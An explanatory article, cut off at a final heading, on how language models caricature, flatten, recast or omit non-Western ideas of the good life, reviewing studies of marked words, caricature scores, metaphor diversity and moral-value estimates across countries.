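# Stereotyping and caricature when language models voice non-Western conceptions of flourishing

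## What it means for a model to voice a conception of the good life

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on an enormous body of earlier writing. Companies build chat assistants on these models, and people ask these assistants about marriage, illness and old age. Some people ask for an answer from the viewpoint of a particular tradition or group. A student might ask for a Buddhist view of ambition, a teacher might ask for Confucian and Ubuntu answers to compare, and a social scientist might have the model fill in a questionnaire as a Peruvian farmer would. The people being portrayed did not help write the answer, and many readers could not tell whether it portrays them accurately. Researchers have begun to study how accurate these portrayals are and how they tend to go wrong.

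### What a conception of flourishing contains

"Flourishing" is the usual English word for a life that goes well as a whole. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025), which presents a test for AI systems, uses the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's definition, "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good". Researchers who measure flourishing typically look at health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships, according to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which argues for building AI systems that support human flourishing. Most people could accept VanderWeele's definition because it leaves open what "good" means, but it arguably assumes that the unit to assess is a single person's life.

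A conception of flourishing is an account of what makes a human life go well, including its reasons, its practices and its view of what a person is. Laukkonen and colleagues summarise the Confucian ideal as harmony, reached through the obligations of one's relationships and through moral self-cultivation within a hierarchy. The Buddhist ideal is liberation from craving and misperception rather than the accumulation of pleasant experiences. Ubuntu, from southern Africa, holds that one becomes fully a person through other people. Buen vivir ("living well") is the Spanish name for a family of Andean ideals in which a community seeks a balanced life with the natural world instead of ever-growing consumption.

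A model can state a tradition's ideal correctly in one sentence and still miss the rest of its conception of the good life. Confucians, for example, also have a view of the person, as someone's child and someone's friend before she is someone with preferences. They have practices such as ritual, mourning and study, and they treat a body of classical texts and its commentators as authorities. They also inherit disagreements with one another, such as whether human nature tends towards the good, as Mencius taught, or is bad and needs training, as Xunzi taught.

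### How a model comes to speak for one

Developers first pretrain a model on books, news articles and web forums, adjusting it until it predicts well how a passage continues. To continue a forum argument or a sermon plausibly, the model has to capture who is talking and what that person would write next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, calls these simulated characters personas and compares the pretrained model to an author with a large cast of characters. On this view, what a model can write in the voice of an Ubuntu elder depends on what people have written about Ubuntu, in which languages and for whom.

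Post-training comes next and often uses preference tuning, in which people or other models compare candidate answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Marks and colleagues argue that this stage mostly refines one character among many, the helpful "Assistant" whom users meet, though they are unsure how complete this account is. The values the model picks up at this stage come from the preferences of whoever compares the answers, since, as Laukkonen and colleagues point out, the mechanism itself favours no particular set of values.

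A model's default voice is what it says about a question when no culture or tradition is named. This default can look neutral because nobody has labelled it. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) cites earlier findings that models trained mostly on English text lean towards Western values, especially when the prompt is in English. But calling the default American is too simple, at least for the one model and task tested in *Metaphors We Compute By* (Chang, Qu and Li, 2026). Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote 600 metaphors in English for five concepts, under five named countries and with no country named, and the researchers measured how similar the sets were in meaning. For death, the default metaphors were closer to the American ones than to the Chinese, Indian or Brazilian ones. For success, they were closer to the Japanese ones than to the American ones, and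 for family there was no significant difference.

Users and researchers can move a model away from its default in several ways. The most common in research is the persona prompt, an instruction to answer as, or for, a member of a named group, country or tradition. These prompts are usually simple. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes a short text, added to the question, that tells the model to respond from the perspective of a demographic subgroup. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) lists three standard versions, in which the model answers as a typical human, as a typical person from a given country, or as someone with a given social profile. None of these mentions a tradition, but a user can also name one. The wording then determines whether the model should report on the tradition ("What do Buddhists teach about ambition?") or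 speak as a member of it ("Answer as a Buddhist").

The remaining route is to change the language of the prompt. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that the same model could express different cultural values when asked the same question in Chinese and in English. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, compared changing the language with naming the country on six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Switching from English to Simplified Chinese reduced the models' total distance from survey figures for China by 15.2%, while staying in English and naming China reduced it by 29.8%. Neither method brought GPT-5 or the DeepSeek models close to the Chinese figures. Changing the language also often fails to specify a single culture, because many languages are shared by several. A question in Spanish, for example, does not distinguish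 Madrid from an Aymara town in Bolivia.

### Four faults

Suppose a user asks a model to answer the question "What makes a life go well?" as a Confucian. An adequate answer might be, "A life goes well as you grow into your roles, as a daughter, a friend, a colleague, and learn to fill them with real care. We have always argued about how much of that goodness is in us from the start." This answer is invented, as are the other sample answers to this question below.

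Exaggeration means showing a group as further from a reference group than it is. For example, a model voicing a Confucian view might say, "My own wishes count for nothing. A life goes well when the son obeys the father." Deference is a duty in Confucian texts, but so is remonstrating with a father who is in the wrong, and the answer omits this second duty. Caricature is exaggeration of the traits that set a subject apart, to the point where those traits identify it. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), who built a formal measure of caricature in *CoMPosT*, stress that a caricature keeps some truth to its subject, so a complete distortion would not count as one. The opposite error, understatement, shows a group as closer to the reference group than it is.

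Flattening leaves out the variety and disagreement inside a group or tradition. A single answer may not reveal it. If a user asks five times and each time receives some version of "Harmony in the family is the root of a good life" (another invented example), each answer is defensible, but together they reduce a tradition of some 2,500 years to a single idea. Chang and colleagues found a real instance when they asked for metaphors for death associated with India. Of the 20 outputs, 17 described a clay pot that shatters so that the air inside rejoins the sky. The image is genuine, but it comes from Advaita Vedanta, one school of Hindu philosophy, and India has many other ways of thinking about death.

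Recasting is harder to spot. It restates a tradition's claims in another moral vocabulary, here usually that of autonomy, choice and well-being, so that their content changes. An invented example is: "Confucian wisdom reminds us that strong relationships support your well-being. Choose the roles that feel authentic to you, and let harmony be a form of self-care." The terms are Confucian but the reasoning is not, because the duties now matter only for what they do for the person who has them, and she may drop any that stop helping her. Chang and colleagues draw a similar contrast between cultural "thinking" and mere "translation", which puts a dominant framework into local expressions. But some living Confucians do argue from autonomy, and an answer that follows them recasts nothing. Whether an answer is recasting therefore depends on whose views it is meant to represent.

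Finally, omission can occur when a user asks what makes a life go well without naming a tradition. In an invented example, a model might answer, "Good health, close relationships, meaningful work and the freedom to pursue your own goals." Nothing in this answer is false, and no short answer could include every tradition. The fault is leaving a tradition out unless the user names it, while presenting the answer as what makes anyone's life go well. Users who already know the word "Ubuntu" can ask about it, but those who don't won't learn from such an answer that anyone thinks differently.

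### Why the faults come apart

The faults often occur together. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models and found that text written for Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas tended to vary less than text for other ethnic groups and to contain more marked words, which present the group as a departure from an unstated norm. The faults are still separate problems, because a model can have any one of them without the others, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

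An invented calculation shows this for exaggeration and flattening. Suppose a hundred adherents rate the statement "A grown child should put her parents' wishes before her own" from 1 to 10. Half answer 4 and half answer 8, so the average is 6. In a reference group the average is 3.

- A model that answers 6 every time reproduces the average exactly. It exaggerates nothing, and it has wiped out the disagreement entirely.
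- A model that answers 6 half the time and 10 half the time preserves the spread of opinion. It puts the average at 8, however, and so turns a real gap of 3 points between the groups into a gap of 5.

Portraying each individual more faithfully does not necessarily make the portrayal of the group more accurate. *Personas Are Not People* (Xiao et al., 2026) reports that the models that kept most closely to each assigned persona produced the most polarised populations.

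Both of these checks can miss recasting. An answer might be full of ancestral altars, tea and quotations from the *Analects*, and differ each time, yet still justify every duty by its benefits to the self. Fixing omission also doesn't guarantee that the other three problems are fixed. Once the user names the tradition, it is no longer missing, but the model can then begin to exaggerate it.

### Four standards of comparison

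All of these definitions involve an implicit comparison. Whether a portrait is exaggerated depends on what the group is like, and whether it is flat depends on how much the group's members differ. Researchers therefore have to choose a standard for judging the model's answer, and that choice largely determines which faults they can find. Four such standards appear in the literature.

The easiest comparison to make is with the model's default voice. Cheng and colleagues compare what a model writes for a persona with what it writes for an unmarked "person", which isolates the effect of naming the group and requires no human participants. They warn that this default is specific to the model and context, and that even the English word "person" is often conflated with "man". Distance from the default shows that the model treats a group as different, but real Buddhists presumably do differ from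 the default voice, and the comparison alone doesn't show how much of the portrayed difference is accurate.

Some studies compare models' answers with survey averages from real people. Luther and Brown had each model complete a 24-question international values survey 20 times under each combination of language and prompt, converted the averaged answers into scores on six cultural dimensions, and added up the distances from a country's published scores. The method gives a clear number and can cover many places. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* compares five models across 107 countries and territories. But an average doesn't measure spread, so a model whose answers never vary can still score perfectly. A national average also mixes traditions. The Chinese average pools Confucians, Buddhists, Christians, Communists and many people who would accept none of those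 labels, so closeness to it is not evidence that a model renders Confucianism well.

Canonical texts are the natural standard for doctrine. They are the best check on recasting, since a reader can look up whether Mencius gives the reason that the model attributes to him, and they also show what an answer has left out. But adherents do not simply live by these texts, and anyone who selects the canon takes a side in the tradition's disputes. Texts are also a weaker standard for some traditions. Ubuntu was passed on through speech and custom long before philosophers wrote it down, and much of the writing on buen vivir is only a few decades old.

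The remaining option is to have native readers, people who hold the tradition or grew up in it, judge the answers directly. They can notice a false tone or a missing reason that no questionnaire would pick up. Outsiders are poor substitutes because people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have little personal experience with. Cheng and colleagues cite this finding from psychology as a reason not to judge simulations by how believable they seem. But native readers disagree with one another, as members of any living tradition do, so a study that averages their verdicts can again make the tradition look more uniform than it is. A panel of three from the same university may also share a blind spot.

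### An older form of the worry

Long before language models, the literary scholar Edward Said made the classic case against speaking for other people's cultures. His *Orientalism* (1978) examines what British, French and later American writers wrote about the East, chiefly the Arab and Islamic world. In the introduction, excerpted on The Victorian Web, he defines Orientalism in its general sense as "a style of thought" based on a distinction between the Orient and the West. One of his examples is Gustave Flaubert's account of an Egyptian courtesan, Kuchuk Hanem. She never described her own feelings or history. Flaubert, a wealthy foreigner, described them for her and told his readers how she was typically Oriental, and his portrait became an influential model. Said argues that such writings drew on one another more than on the people they described, and that their authority came from the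 power behind them. Historians still dispute whether he was fair to the scholars he discussed.

Said deliberately studied the portraits' style, imagery and narrative voice rather than their accuracy. His method therefore needs none of the four standards, and it can reveal things that the standards do not, such as admiration that still treats the East as outside ordinary reason. But because it sets accuracy aside, it cannot show how far a portrait departs from the people portrayed.

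Shahid (2026), in *Computational Orientalism*, tries to turn Said's argument into a measure for model text, with seven features each scored from 0 to 3. Several resemble the four faults. "Homogenization" is close to flattening, and "Epistemic Center", which means treating Western frameworks as plain analysis and others as merely cultural, relates to both recasting and omission. Across 280 conversations about the Middle East, GPT-4 averaged 1.73 and Falcon3-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model built in Abu Dhabi, averaged 2.18. In 87.9% of the GPT-4 conversations, the scoring also flagged a disclaimer such as "there is enormous diversity, but generally speaking", followed by the generalisation it disclaimed. This evidence is weak because another AI model did the scoring and Shahid reports no formal check against independent human coders. Still, the pattern is easy to recognise, and it matters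 when testing for flattening because mentioning a tradition's diversity does not describe it.

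## How naming a culture narrows what a model writes

Since 2023 researchers have looked for flattening and caricature by having a model write hundreds of short texts for a named group and hundreds more for no particular group, then checking for statistical differences between the two sets. The named groups are ethnic groups, genders or countries, never traditions such as Confucianism or Ubuntu, so the results bear only indirectly on conceptions of flourishing.

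### Marked words

Linguists call "lioness" marked because it carries an extra ending, while plain "lion" can stand for the whole species. Social categories work similarly. American texts tend to mention a person's race only if she is not white. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, turned this observation into a test for language models. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself" for every combination of five ethnic groups and three genders, and collected 2,700 self-descriptions. They compared how often each word appeared for a group and for its unmarked counterpart, which was white people for ethnicity and men for gender. A word marks the group if the difference is too large to attribute to chance (a z-score above 1.96). For a combined group such as Asian women, the difference must meet this threshold against both counterparts.

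This procedure doesn't need a predefined list of stereotypes, so it can pick up flattering ones that nobody thought to look for. The words that distinguish white personas mostly describe looks, such as "blue", "blonde" and "freckles". For Middle-Eastern personas they include "headscarf", "religious" and "traditional", and for Latino personas "heritage", "family" and "passionate". None of the top words scored as negative on a standard sentiment test. Portrayals of non-Western ideals of the good life are often admiring too, which can make the stereotyping harder to notice. For example, describing every Andean villager as living in harmony with the earth is complimentary but ignores how their lives differ.

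*Marked Personas* also compares the models' texts with human writing, but only by Black and white Americans, whom earlier researchers had given the same prompt. The models' texts scored higher than the human ones on a published list of stereotypical words. However, the list is a crude measure. GPT-3.5's white personas contained more words from the "Black" list than its Black personas did, because it also described white people as tall and athletic.

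Part of the effect seems to come from the label itself. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* found that models used words like "resilience" or "heritage" in fewer self-descriptions when the prompt gave a person's name or was written as an interview than when it simply stated the group. Replacing the label with a name works less well for traditions, because a surname may suggest that someone's family is Korean but not whether she is a Confucian, a Buddhist or a Presbyterian.

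### Measuring caricature

Marked words show only that a model portrays groups differently. Later in 2023, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang examined in *CoMPosT* the narrower question of whether the image of the group crowds out the topic. Their method uses three sets of text from the same model. If the persona is a Hispanic person and the topic is relationships, the first set consists of online forum comments about relationships, written as if by a Hispanic person. The default-persona set keeps the topic but replaces the Hispanic person with "a person". The default-topic set keeps the Hispanic person and names no topic.

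The next step tests individuation, meaning whether the persona makes a detectable difference. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 80% of the comments to tell the first set from the default-persona set, then tested it on the remaining 20%. If its accuracy is no better than the 50% expected from guessing, the simulation cannot be a caricature, because nothing in it identifies the subject.

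If the simulation passes, the method measures exaggeration. It finds the words that statistically separate the default-topic comments from the default-persona ones. In this example, "community", "heritage" and "proud" lie on the persona side and "partner", "advice" and "years" on the topic side. It then converts the words into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The average of each side gives one end of a line, and the method calculates how far along this line the simulated comments fall:

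score = (s − t) / (p − t)

s, t and p are the average positions of the simulation, the default-persona text and the default-topic text. A score of 0 means the comments read like anyone's remarks on relationships, and a score of 1 means they read like what the model writes for a Hispanic person without a given topic. With invented values of t = −0.2, p = 0.3 and s = 0.1, the score is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

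The researchers ran this on GPT-4 with 15 personas and 30 pairs of topics, each with a general and a specific version, and generated 100 comments for each combination. The classifier beat chance for every persona. The nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas had the highest average exaggeration scores. When GPT-4 commented as the nonbinary persona on how to read guitar music, it wrote about inclusion and authenticity and hardly mentioned reading music. Asian personas scored fairly low, which surprised the researchers and suggests that non-Western labels don't all have the same effect.

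General, uncontroversial topics produced the most caricature. The five worst were health, philosophy and religion, education and communications, relationships, and finance and business. To check the pattern, the researchers made the topic of health more specific in five steps, from the single word "health" to a question about the best thing someone had done for their mental health during a dark period. Caricature scores fell as the topic became more specific.

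On this evidence, "the good life" seems a strong candidate for caricature because it is very general, few people object to it, and it covers health, religion and relationships. But *CoMPosT* did not test it, and the score would be hard to interpret. A nonbinary persona that brings up gender in a comment about cars has strayed from the topic, but a Confucian persona that brings up family roles when asked about the good life is answering the question. The measure could therefore count sound doctrine as exaggeration. The score may also be unstable, because a Confucian persona with no assigned topic will probably talk about how to live anyway. That would put p close to t, and the calculation would then divide by a small number.

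More specific questions, which Cheng and colleagues recommend anyway, avoid much of this difficulty. The question "Should I turn down a job abroad to look after my father?" gives a Confucian persona a choice to weigh, and general remarks about harmony would plainly not answer it.

The score also compares a portrayal with the model's own idea of the group, so a low score doesn't mean the portrayal is free of stereotypes. When given no topic, GPT-4's woman persona praised her new vacuum cleaner. Her comments on other topics didn't sound much like that, and they scored low for caricature despite containing other stereotypes. These scores also don't show how current models would do. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating groups of agents, reproduced the set-up, but with GPT-3.5-turbo, which is even older than GPT-4.

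### Countries marked as traditional

Both of these methods start from American social categories. In *CULTURE-GEN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used countries instead. They had GPT-4 and two smaller open models, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, complete prompts about a neighbour, such as "My neighbor is Algerian. For dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". They covered 110 countries and regions and eight topics, including music, clothing and the picture on the front door, with 100 completions each.

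The researchers counted two kinds of marker. One is the word "traditional" or the name of the culture, as in "traditional Algerian cuisine", and the other is an explanation in parentheses, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)", written for a reader unfamiliar with the dish. For Asian, Eastern European and African-Islamic countries, they report the "traditional" marker in up to 30% of Llama 2's completions and almost all of GPT-4's. When the prompt named no nationality, either marker appeared in at most 3 out of 100 completions for every model and topic except GPT-4 on food, where the figure was 10.

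Part of that gap comes from how markers are counted. A completion that says "Algerian food" counts as marked because it names the culture, while a prompt without a nationality gives the model no name to repeat. The differences between named countries are more informative, and they do not follow a clear split between the West and everyone else. In Mistral's completions, the English-speaking, Nordic and Latin American countries had the fewest markers, while Eastern Europe was among the more heavily marked regions.

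People practise traditions of living well today, in flats and offices as well as villages, but the word "traditional" makes them sound like part of the past. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) shows how this can shape a whole story. For the study, gpt-4o-mini wrote 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. The national symbols changed from country to country, but the plot overwhelmingly stayed the same. The main character lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising a community event. The stories had almost no romance and sanitised real conflicts. This plot comes closer to a conception of flourishing than anything in *CULTURE-GEN*, but the model gave nearly every country much the same one. The study was still awaiting peer review when it appeared.

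Li and colleagues also measured variety by counting how many different dishes, songs or garments each model produced for a country. They found large differences between regions and suggested that the amount of training text about a country is an important factor. They compared each country's rank by variety with its rank by how often it appeared alongside the topic in a public re-creation of Llama 2's training data. Countries that appeared more often tended to get more variety from Mistral on six of the eight topics, but less variety from Llama 2 on all eight. Scarcity of text may well matter, but this comparison does not establish that it does.

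### Six hundred metaphors

Chang and colleagues' metaphor experiment directly tests whether naming a country makes a model's writing less varied. Gemini 3 Flash Preview completed sentences such as "Death is like ..." for five concepts (time, death, success, family and freedom). It completed each sentence 20 times with no culture specified and 20 times per country using a "culturally grounded metaphor associated with" the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil. The prompt told the model to avoid "tourist clichés and shallow stereotypes".

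The researchers turned each sentence into an embedding and calculated the cosine distance for all 190 pairs in a set of 20. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 0 when the embeddings capture no difference in meaning between two sentences, and its theoretical maximum is 2. A low average means the model kept writing nearly the same thing. The table gives the averages that Chang and colleagues report, and its last row is the mean of each column.

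| Concept | Default | Brazil | Japan | China | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.215 | 0.169 | 0.180 | 0.203 | 0.135 | 0.145 |
| Death | 0.191 | 0.145 | 0.210 | 0.076 | 0.066 | 0.133 |
| Success | 0.225 | 0.166 | 0.092 | 0.150 | 0.221 | 0.186 |
| Family | 0.171 | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.132 | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Freedom | 0.228 | 0.193 | 0.151 | 0.141 | 0.163 | 0.114 |
| Mean | 0.206 | 0.161 | 0.149 | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.139 |

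The figure was lowest for metaphors about death in India, where 17 of the 20 used a shattering clay pot, so 136 of the 190 pairs compared one pot with another. It was next lowest for death in China, where the great majority described a fallen leaf returning to its roots, an old idiom that people more often use for emigrants who go home in old age.

### The pot and the sky

The clay pot is a serious image with a long history. Chang and colleagues connect it with the Sanskrit term *ghata-akasha*, the space inside a pot. Advaita, a school whose name means "non-dual", teaches that a person's innermost self is identical with brahman, the single reality behind everything. A pot's walls only seem to divide the space inside from the space outside. When the pot breaks, the space inside doesn't go anywhere, because it was never separate. On this view, the individual self is like the space in the pot,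 and only ignorance makes it seem separate.

The metaphor is slightly inaccurate even as Advaita. In this school, a person who dies in ignorance is born again, so the breaking pot fits only the death of someone who has already understood. "Death is like a shattering pot" therefore conflates death with liberation. But the image is also familiar outside philosophy. The fifteenth-century poet Kabir sang of a water pot breaking in water, and mourners at many Hindu cremations break a clay pot, so an Indian reader might well recognise the image and like it.

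The image of the pot becomes misleading when it stands for all of India. Other schools of Vedanta reject the merging it suggests. Ramanuja held that selves remain distinct within God, and Madhva that they are forever different from God, so their followers hope to be with God after death as distinct selves. The Bhagavad Gita compares death to changing worn-out clothes, because another life follows. Jains expect a liberated soul to remain an individual. Buddhists deny that there is a permanent self at all, and the ancient Charvaka materialists thought death was the end. About one Indian in seven is a Muslim, for whom death leads to resurrection and judgement.

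These disagreements are also about how to live. Someone who thinks she is already one with brahman has reason to seek knowledge of that unity, someone who hopes to be with God has reason to practise devotion, and a Charvaka has reason to enjoy herself while she can. Seventeen pots out of 20 leave out these disagreements, which are a large part of what Indian thinkers have said about the good life.

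The ban on clichés did not prevent the repetition and may even have encouraged it. A pot from non-dualist philosophy is not a tourist cliché about India, so in a sense the model complied. Chang and colleagues did not run the prompt without the ban, so its effect is unclear. In a different setting, *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared model-written stories with human ones from a Reddit writing forum and found that the human stories resembled each other less. Negative prompting (telling the model what to avoid) did little to close the gap.

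### Narrower for every country

The pot is the striking case, but the bottom row of the table is better evidence of what naming a culture does in general. The default averages about 0.21, while the five countries average between 0.14 and 0.16, roughly 30% lower overall. Of the 25 figures for named countries, 24 are below the default for the same concept, and the only exception is Japan's figure for death.

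Chang and colleagues put this more weakly, writing that a cultural persona constrains the model "in some cases". They also write that the United States, like the default, shows fairly high diversity for most concepts, but this does not match their numbers. The United States ties with India and China for the lowest mean diversity, and it is not the most varied of the five countries for any concept.

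In this model, naming the United States reduced variety as much as naming India did. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes earlier work in which models wrote more uniformly about subordinate groups than about dominant ones, but that pattern alone would predict little loss of variety for the United States. The most severe repetition did occur for Asian countries, which have the three lowest figures in the table (death in India and China, and success in Japan). So naming any country seems to narrow the output, but near-total repetition appeared only for some.

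Some narrowing is appropriate, because a request for Indian metaphors ought to rule out some that a request for metaphors in general would allow. If a user had asked for an Advaita metaphor, 17 pot metaphors would be repetitive but hardly a misrepresentation. To judge how much narrowing is too much, one would need to know how widely Indians' own metaphors vary.

The size of the drop is also uncertain, partly because Chang and colleagues do not print the exact default prompt. If it left out other instructions along with the country, those instructions could account for part of the difference. Restrictions can reduce variety. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), a prompt that only forbade titles and colons produced significantly less varied ideas than the other nine prompts tested. Embeddings are also an imperfect measure. Twenty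 sentences full of Indian rivers and temples will have somewhat similar embeddings even if they make different points. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and Ding, 2026) found that embedding similarity matched human judgements of meaning less well than a sentence-by-sentence comparison did. Neither problem explains away the pots, which anyone can count by reading the text.

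A high score can mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding a stereotype. Success in India scored 0.221, almost as high as the default, with metaphors that ranged over stepwells, hand-loomed textiles and the training of a raga musician. All three come from India's heritage, and none involves passing the civil service exam or starting a company in Bengaluru. A measure of variety cannot detect the "traditional" marker that *CULTURE-GEN* counted, so a model could vary its output endlessly while using only traditional images.

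Answers written with no culture named are also varied only by comparison with those where one is named. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models write 50 metaphors each about time, with no culture named. The 1,250 results fell into two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Across 100 open-ended requests, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. They used a different embedding model from Chang and colleagues, so that figure is not comparable with the 0.21. Newer models do not seem more varied. Qiu and colleagues compared releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that, on most of the measures that changed, a model's answers had become more alike.

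Describing a person more fully, as "a 70-year-old retired teacher from Kerala" rather than "an Indian", may not restore the variety lost by naming a culture, though *CoMPosT* suggests trying personas with many sides. *CULTURE-GEN* found that when an age or gender was added to the nationality, Llama 2 produced only 45% to 70% of the items it had listed for the nationality alone, and few new ones. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found across several models that more elaborate personas became harder to tell apart, both in the models' internal representations and in their behaviour. That study was not about culture in particular, but it suggests that adding detail to a cultural persona may not help.

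### How American the default is

Chang and colleagues also tested whether the default leans towards the West. For each concept, they averaged the 20 default embeddings into a central point, did the same for each country, and checked whether the default was closer to the United States than to Japan, China, India or Brazil. They used a randomisation test to estimate how often a difference that large would arise by chance.

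In six of the 20 comparisons, the default metaphors were significantly closer to the American ones than to the other country's. The reverse was true in two, and the remaining 12 showed no significant difference. Three of the six were comparisons of metaphors for death. The default metaphors for time were closer to the American ones than to the Indian or Brazilian ones. For freedom, they were closer to the American ones than to the Indian ones, but even closer to the Brazilian ones.

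With 20 tests at the 5% level, about one will be significant by chance, and Chang and colleagues mention no correction for this. Both results that go against the United States are significant only at the 5% level, as is the one for freedom and India, while the results for death are much stronger. The United States is also the only clearly Western country in the test, so "Western" is a broad label for the comparison. The results are best read as showing that this model's default leans American on death, probably on time, and not reliably on the rest. *CULTURE-GEN* supports a broader Western lean on more everyday matters. When the prompt named no nationality, the output of GPT-4 and Mistral overlapped most with the items they associated with Western European, English-speaking and Nordic countries.

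All 600 metaphors came from a single model and were in English. The language may matter a good deal. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared telling a model that it is a native speaker of a language with having it write in that language, using Claude Opus 4.6, a small Gemma model and 12 languages other than English. The persona's advice was more direct, less formal and less concrete than the advice written in the language itself, and it used cognitive reframing, a therapy technique, differently. Metaphors for death written in Hindi or Tamil might therefore vary more than these did, or they might converge on a different metaphor.

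The missing human baseline is the more serious gap. Survey comparisons have one, but only for ratings on a scale, not for images and reasons. If twenty Indians were asked for a metaphor for death, some would probably give the same answer, as people do with proverbs, but it is hard to believe that 17 of them would choose the pot.

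## Comparing the voices with the people they speak for

If a model describes Nigerians differently from Americans, it may be exaggerating or understating the difference. To find out which, researchers have to ask Nigerians and Americans. Several studies have now asked people and models the same questions. The participants were residents of a country or members of an ethnic group, not adherents of a named tradition, and they gave ratings rather than reasons.

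### Measuring the gap

A simple ratio helps to keep the possible results apart. It is only an illustration, and none of the studies below uses it. Take two groups, A and B, and divide the gap that the model shows between them by the gap that people show:

ratio of gaps = (model's A − model's B) / (people's A − people's B)

In the earlier invented example, people rate the statement "A grown child should put her parents' wishes before her own" from 1 to 10. Group A averages 6 and group B averages 3, so the human gap is 3 points. The table shows four invented models.

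| Model's average for A | Model's average for B | Model's gap | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 1.67 | Exaggeration |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Accurate gap |
| 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.33 | Understatement |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | −0.33 | Wrong direction |

The ratio can hide errors. A model that gives A an 8 and B a 5 also scores 1, although both of its averages are 2 points too high. And if people in the two groups barely differ, a small error in the model's answers can produce a very large ratio. The ratio is therefore best read alongside the error for each group.

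Measuring flattening requires a second ratio, the spread of the model's answers divided by the spread of people's answers. If half of group A answers 4 and the other half answers 8, the average is 6 and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 2. A model that answers 5 half the time and 7 half the time has the same average but a standard deviation of 1, so the ratio is 0.5 and the model shows only half the group's disagreement.

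### Moral values in 48 countries

Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can estimate a country's moral values. Their study appeared in the journal PNAS, and Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, describes it in detail. The human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries (a preprint gives 93,198), who had rated statements from 1 to 5 on a questionnaire about six kinds of moral concern:

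- Care is compassion for others.
- Equality is the wish that people fare alike.
- Proportionality is the wish that rewards match merit.
- Loyalty is solidarity with one's group.
- Authority is deference to leaders and traditions.
- Purity is concern with sanctity and with avoiding degradation.

The researchers weighted the answers by age and sex to match each country's population. They then asked several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would respond to the same statements. They repeated every question ten times and collected 103,680 responses, or 2,160 per country. They also ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro. In every test the models estimated other people's answers rather than speaking as members of the group, so the results show more about how a model describes Moroccans than about how it would speak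 as one.

The GPT models overestimated how much people care about morality overall in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries including Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Zewail, quoted in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), says the models portray less Western nations as "less morally concerned than they actually are". For individual values, the models tended to overestimate concern for Care and Authority in Western countries, and they underestimated concern for Equality and Purity in most countries, especially the less Westernised ones.

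Zewail and colleagues use "stereotyping" in their title to mean a pattern that psychologists call valence inaccuracy, in which people credit groups like their own with more good qualities than those groups have, and other groups with fewer. This kind of stereotype need not exaggerate how far apart the groups are. The word could therefore mislead readers, who would expect a caricature of a devout society to have too much Purity in it, when these estimates had too little.

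Whether it does depends on which group really scores higher. Suppose a model always rates the Western country 0.3 points too high and the non-Western country 0.3 points too low. If the true averages are 3.4 and 4.2, the model reports 3.7 and 3.9. It has shrunk a gap of 0.8 to 0.2, for a ratio of 0.25. But if the true averages are 3.6 and 3.4, the model reports 3.9 and 3.1, and the ratio is 4. The same two errors give severe understatement in one case and gross exaggeration in the other. (These numbers are invented.)

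The study's summary measure also doesn't show the direction of the model's errors. For each country, the researchers squared the model's errors on the six values, added them up and took the square root. This Euclidean distance was largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Because squaring removes the sign, a country whose values a model rates far too high can get the same distance as one whose values it rates far too low.

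Two further checks make it less likely that the pattern comes from English prompts or from one psychological theory. The researchers gave translated surveys to another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and prompted the models in the same languages, which included Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. The researchers also switched to Morality-as-Cooperation, a theory that divides morality into seven ways of cooperating, such as helping family and returning favours. With data from 63 countries in 29 languages, the estimates were again least accurate for non-Western populations.

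The main survey ran online, however, so its respondents may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than their neighbours. If they care less about purity than the average Moroccan does, the models underestimate it by even more than it appears. If they care more about equality, part of the apparent error on Equality comes from the sample. The models are also old, since GPT-4o, the newest of the three GPT models that Dolan names, came out in May 2024.

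### One line from liberal to conservative

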